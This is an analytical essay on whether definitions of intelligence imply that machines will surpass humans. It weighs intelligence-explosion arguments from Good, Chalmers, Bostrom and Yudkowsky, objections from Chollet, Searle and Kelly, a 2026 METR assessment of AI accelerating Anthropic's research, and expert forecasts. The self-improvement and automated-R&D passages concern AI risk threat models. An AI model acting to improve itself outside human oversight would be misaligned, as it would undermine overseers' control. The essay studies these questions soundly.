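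Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A locksmith's firm should hire B, unless its customers mostly own silent locks. The owner of the lock with code 427 has as much reason to worry about C as about either of the others. Aguilera Briones makes the same point about AGI by separating four uses of a definition. A court judging whether a company has built AGI needs a fixed test that independent experts would apply in the same way. A forecaster needs a quantity with a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor legal standard. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness. A regulator who wants to act before a system becomes dangerous needs an early warning, and should accept some false alarms to get it.

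## Does any definition imply that machines will surpass humans?

The forecast that machines will surpass humans combines three claims: there is room above humans on the chosen scale, machines can get there, and they will. Any of these claims can be false. There is no room above humans at noughts and crosses, because a careful human never loses. A scale of speeds has room above the speed of light, but no machine can go that fast. NASA could have sent people to the Moon in 1980, but it didn't.

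A definition of intelligence can show that intelligence above the human level is possible, and occasionally that a machine could reach it. Universal intelligence comes closest to showing both. Some programs score arbitrarily close to AIXI's maximum, so for any person who scores below that maximum, some program scores higher. But the program in the proof relies on a table that might not fit in the observable universe, so under this definition machines can surpass humans only in a mathematical sense.

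On other measures, the task determines whether a machine could score higher than a person. Anyone who opens the three-dial lock gets the maximum 9.97 bits of optimisation power, so no machine can outscore a person who knows the code. The levels of AGI include one for systems that outperform all humans, but defining that level doesn't show that any system can reach it. We also can't infer from a definition what people will build. People who argue that machines will surpass us therefore add claims about evolution, computers or AI research.

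### The example of evolution

Kurzweil argued that people will create machines far more intelligent than themselves. He rated the intelligence of natural selection only just above zero, yet it created humans, so he concluded that an intelligence can create another far greater than itself. In 1999 he expected such machines within the lifetimes of most of his readers.

Natural selection is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can create an intelligence greater than its own, but it does not show that people can do so on purpose. Einstein's parents produced someone more intelligent than themselves, but they could not have designed him. The counterexample also depends on counting time as a resource. If we count only results, it is not obvious that natural selection created anything greater than itself.

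Kurzweil thinks that machines will surpass us because of his "law of accelerating returns". He defines order as information that fits a purpose, and expects it to grow exponentially because evolution and technology build on the order they have already produced. Critics reply that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent. Kurzweil answered them in 2005, in a chapter that Alan reprints in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He accepted that growth has limits but calculated that they are remote. In principle, a one-kilogram computer could perform 10^42 calculations per second, about 10^16 times as many as all living brains together.

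A factor of 10^16 leaves a lot of room for more computing, but calculation is not the same as intelligence. That factor is about 53 doublings, so it would let exhaustive search handle logical formulas with only 53 more variables.

Yudkowsky also starts from evolution, but he is more interested in what happens when an optimiser improves itself. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), he distinguishes an optimiser from its products. Natural selection has produced cats, which are far more complicated than mutation and selection, but cats do not change how natural selection works. A few products did change it and made evolution faster, such as sexual reproduction, which recombines the genes of two parents.

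People design things much faster than natural selection does. Yudkowsky notes that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But we have the same basic brain as the first farmers, and inventions like writing and science only help us use it better. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is a mistake to forecast its progress by extending a graph of past progress. He adds that being free to rewrite its code would not help a weak AI, just as being free to redesign its brain would not help a chimpanzee.

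People often object that each equal improvement might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards humans. But this assumes that we can recognise equal steps. Whether our evolution sped up or slowed down depends on how many units of improvement we count between an ape and a person, and he offers no unit. He calls the argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

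### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about machine self-improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

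An ultraintelligent machine is, by Good's definition, better than us at designing machines, but the definition does not show that anyone can build one or that an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110. If each new machine adds half as much as the one before, the next two score 115 and 117.5, and no machine ever reaches 120.

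In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the missing premise, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the scores are 100, 110, 121 and so on, and the 25th successor scores over 1,000.

"Ten per cent more intelligent" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which the usual intelligence tests don't provide. Chalmers suggested that the argument for an intelligence explosion can do without one if some ability helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and tends to rise together with the abilities we care about. This is an improvement because it replaces an argument about definitions with a search for such an ability. Chalmers also allowed that a disaster, an unexpected obstacle or a decision not to build the machines could prevent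 the explosion.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the speed of self-improvement into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

He uses "optimisation power" to mean the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, not a number of bits. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose that an AI at level 10 does all the work of improving itself, that its effort equals its level, and that recalcitrance is 10. It then improves by one level a month. When it reaches level 20, it will improve by two levels a month if recalcitrance is still 10, but by only half a level a month if recalcitrance has risen to 40. The formula is consistent with both outcomes, so we can't tell from it which to expect.

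The philosopher David Thorstad objects that claims about the growth of intelligence often lack a unit. Without one, people can describe the same progress as steady or explosive. In chess ratings, for example, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose each doubling of a program's computing power adds 70 points. Ten doublings, which require 1,024 times as much computing power, then add 700 points and multiply the odds against a fixed opponent by 56. The rating rises linearly with the number of doublings, while the odds grow exponentially. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore has to say whether they are measuring something like the rating or something like the odds.

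### Can a program make itself more complex?

Self-improvement has one mathematical limit. In 2010 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney considered a program that repeatedly writes an improved version of itself without outside input. We can reproduce the millionth version from just the original program and the number 1,000,000, by running the process and stopping at that version. Writing the number takes about 20 bits, so a million rounds of self-improvement raise the program's Kolmogorov complexity by only about 20 bits, plus a small constant.

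If intelligence were a kind of complexity, such a program could hardly become more intelligent. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) that a limit on complexity need not limit ability. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program may do something impressive after enough computation, and AIXI itself has a short definition.

In 2017, for example, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and after three days it played far better than people. Anyone with the original program and the random numbers it used could reproduce the trained player. Training therefore added little to the program's complexity beyond those random numbers, but it greatly increased the program's ability.

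Mahoney's limit matters for the simplest version of Kosoy's measure, goal-directed intelligence, in which an agent's score cannot exceed the length of the shortest program for its behaviour. A program that improves itself in isolation therefore cannot score much more than the length of the original program. The version that also gives credit for computing time avoids this limit. In any case, AI systems usually learn from text, experiments and users, so they are not isolated in Mahoney's sense.

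### Better results without understanding

Some disagreement about superhuman machines comes from the word "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, avoid the word because people associate it with virtues such as honesty and modesty. They mention an AI researcher who suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They prefer the term "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals in many environments, whatever those goals are. The definition doesn't imply that a superoptimizer built to make paperclips will be honest or decide that it has made enough.

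The new name "superoptimizer" prevents some bad inferences, but it is not evidence that such a machine is possible. Muehlhauser and Helm rely on the arguments of Good and others for that claim. They add that a superoptimizer would not have to be conscious or understand anything.

The philosopher John Searle thinks that a machine without a mental life has no intelligence in the ordinary sense. Reviewing Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books in 1999, he imagined a man in a room who doesn't know chess but has a rule book. People hand him symbols that stand for positions on a board, and he looks up which symbols to hand back. With a good enough book he will win, without knowing that he is playing chess. Searle holds that Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, understood no more than this man. He also compares a computer simulation of the brain to a simulation of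 the stomach, which will never digest a pizza.

However, Searle does not deny that machines can outperform people. He accepts all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power for the sake of argument, and he even allows us to call a chess machine more intelligent than the world champion in a metaphorical sense, because it gets better results. Researchers' measures for machines all depend on results or behaviour, so machines could score above humans on them even if his objection is correct. His objection does count against inferring from a high score that a machine is conscious.

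Kurzweil complained in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that Searle assumes his conclusion. In his 2005 reply, Kurzweil compared the man in Searle's Chinese room to a computer's processor, which is only one part of the system. The system as a whole might understand, just as a person understands English even though none of their neurons do. This is a fair reply to the thought experiment, but it does not show that any actual computer understands anything.

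### Intelligence and its surroundings

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He said that intelligence is always part of a wider system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so we cannot make a "brain in a jar" as intelligent as we like. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also said that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence.

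Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He agrees that no method does well in every conceivable universe, but argues that our universe has patterns and that some methods can find more of them than others.

He illustrates this with ways to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about 67 per cent. With enough tosses, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed method on the 73 per cent coin, and it also works for a coin that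 lands heads 7 per cent of the time. But if heads and tails alternate, Laplace's rule stays close to 50 per cent, whereas a person soon spots the pattern. An ideal predictor that considered every computable pattern would be more general than a person.

Nobody can run that ideal predictor, but the example shows that "more general" can have a clear meaning and that human generality is not the maximum. Yudkowsky also points out that people can work on the Moon and fly aeroplanes, although evolution did not prepare them for either.

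His other example, AlphaGo Zero, is a less convincing reply to Chollet. It learned Go without centuries of human knowledge of the game, but a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games in days. A machine that develops medicines has to wait to see how patients respond. Chollet's point about surroundings is therefore a reason to expect slower progress in some fields, but it doesn't prove that machines cannot surpass us.

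In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) goes further than Chollet and treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system behaves in a situation, not as a property of the system. On this view, we cannot say that machines surpass humans until we specify the situations. Klotz also doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Because this argument is about the value of intelligence rather than the amount, it does not affect the forecast that machines will surpass humans. It does show that a machine could be more intelligent than us without being better at surviving in the long run.

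### At least as good at everything

The writer Kevin Kelly objected in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. But the forecast that machines will surpass humans doesn't require a single scale, because a machine could be better than humans on every dimension.

If a machine does at least as well as a person on every task we consider, it ranks at least as high on any measure that depends only on performance and never falls when performance on a task improves. Earlier we imagined a machine that scored 90 at proving theorems, 80 at writing code and 40 at folding laundry, against a person's 70, 60 and 50. If its laundry score rises to 55, the choice of weights no longer affects which of them ranks higher. Even if laundry counts for 80 per cent of the total and the other two tasks for 10 per cent each, the machine wins by 61 to 53. Kelly could still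 say that the machine is not "smarter" in any single sense, but it would do at least as well as the person at every task on the list.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is an example of dominance, since it surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. But someone who predicts dominance has to limit the list of tasks, because no agent dominates another across all computable environments. They also have to decide whether to compare the machine with a typical adult, the best person at each task or a team of specialists. People and machines need comparable conditions too, such as the same time limit and access to the same tools.

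Dominance is also hard to establish because a single exception disproves it. If a machine has a 99 per cent chance of matching people on each task, and the tasks are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of matching them on all of 100 tasks and almost no chance on all of 1,000. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that checking each task is also getting harder, at least for abilities relevant to AI research. People were still better than models at designing useful evaluations that month, so machines did not yet dominate people even at desk work.

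Under a measure that counts resources, a person can rank above a machine that dominates them. Suppose that the machine scores 90 with 1,000 units of energy and the person scores 70 with 20. The machine gets 0.09 points per unit and the person gets 3.5. The person could therefore rank higher under both Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" and Chis-Ciure and Levin's comparison with blind search. We could treat low energy use as one more task on the list, but then the machine would have to use less energy as well as perform better to dominate.

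A capable machine can still score poorly on some measures of intelligence. Chollet's formula measures learning, so it gives no credit to a machine that has nothing left to learn, and the Turing test scores a machine on how human it seems.

### Intelligence and power

Muehlhauser and Helm define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects that such a definition confuses intelligence with power. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks powerful people mostly owe their success to authority and the cooperation of others. By contrast, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

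We can separate the two by asking how other people would have done in the same position. Suppose a ruler achieves a goal that half of all people would have achieved with the same army and officials. Relative to that baseline, the ruler's success counts as only one bit of optimisation power. Legg and Hutter's average has a similar effect because it covers many environments, most of which do not provide an army.

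Once we make this separation, however, we can't infer that a more intelligent machine will be more powerful. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A commenter replied that the comparison with individuals is misleading, because thousands of copies of one AI could work towards the same goals, combining a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people. That would give machines an advantage no single genius has had, but it would come from numbers and cooperation as well as intelligence.

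### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether machines will surpass humans depends partly on how fast they are improving and whether they contribute to their own improvement. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of work at the company and about 15 staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

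METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

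If METR is right, something like the feedback that Good and Chalmers described has already begun. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR warns that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence would not settle the question.

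The estimate depends heavily on whether it includes internal models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but cited its expectations for future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

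Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Progress comes from computing power and from better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so methods must improve three times as fast as usual.

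Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra also allows for easy discoveries running out sooner, and estimates roughly ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

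These figures depend heavily on the doubling. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 in the same example, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers need to do only about 3.2 times as much work, before allowing for the loss of easy discoveries. Cotra acknowledges that the figure of ten is very uncertain. She writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that a feedback loop seen for about a year, mostly on well-defined tasks, will continue on tasks where success is harder to check.

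We also cannot work out from the pace of progress alone how far machines are from surpassing humans. A capability index compares models with one another and does not mark a human level. To predict a date from its trend, someone has to decide what a machine must do to surpass us.

### A date for what?

Some of the dates are already in the past.

| What machines have to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1997 |
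| Predict text from the internet better than people | By 2022 |
| Play the ARC-AGI-3 games as efficiently as typical successful first-time players | September 2026 |
| Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 to 2050 (forecast) |

The forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on machines reaching this milestone during the century. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of that and gives a median date of 2050, their overall probability of machines reaching it by 2050 is 30 per cent.

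The word "every" helps to explain why these dates are so late. Suppose that machines overtake professionals in most occupations by 2030 but don't overtake them in the last one until 2050. Someone who averages over occupations could reasonably say that machines surpassed people around 2030, while someone who requires machines to be better in every one would say 2050, even though both agree about what happened in each occupation.

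The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so its members might give earlier dates now. They already seem to have been more optimistic about AI than researchers surveyed earlier. Klotz cites a survey by Müller and Bostrom, published in 2016, in which the median AI researcher expected an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. That survey asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 2026 panel gave nearly the same dates for a milestone that excluded physical work but was otherwise much harder.
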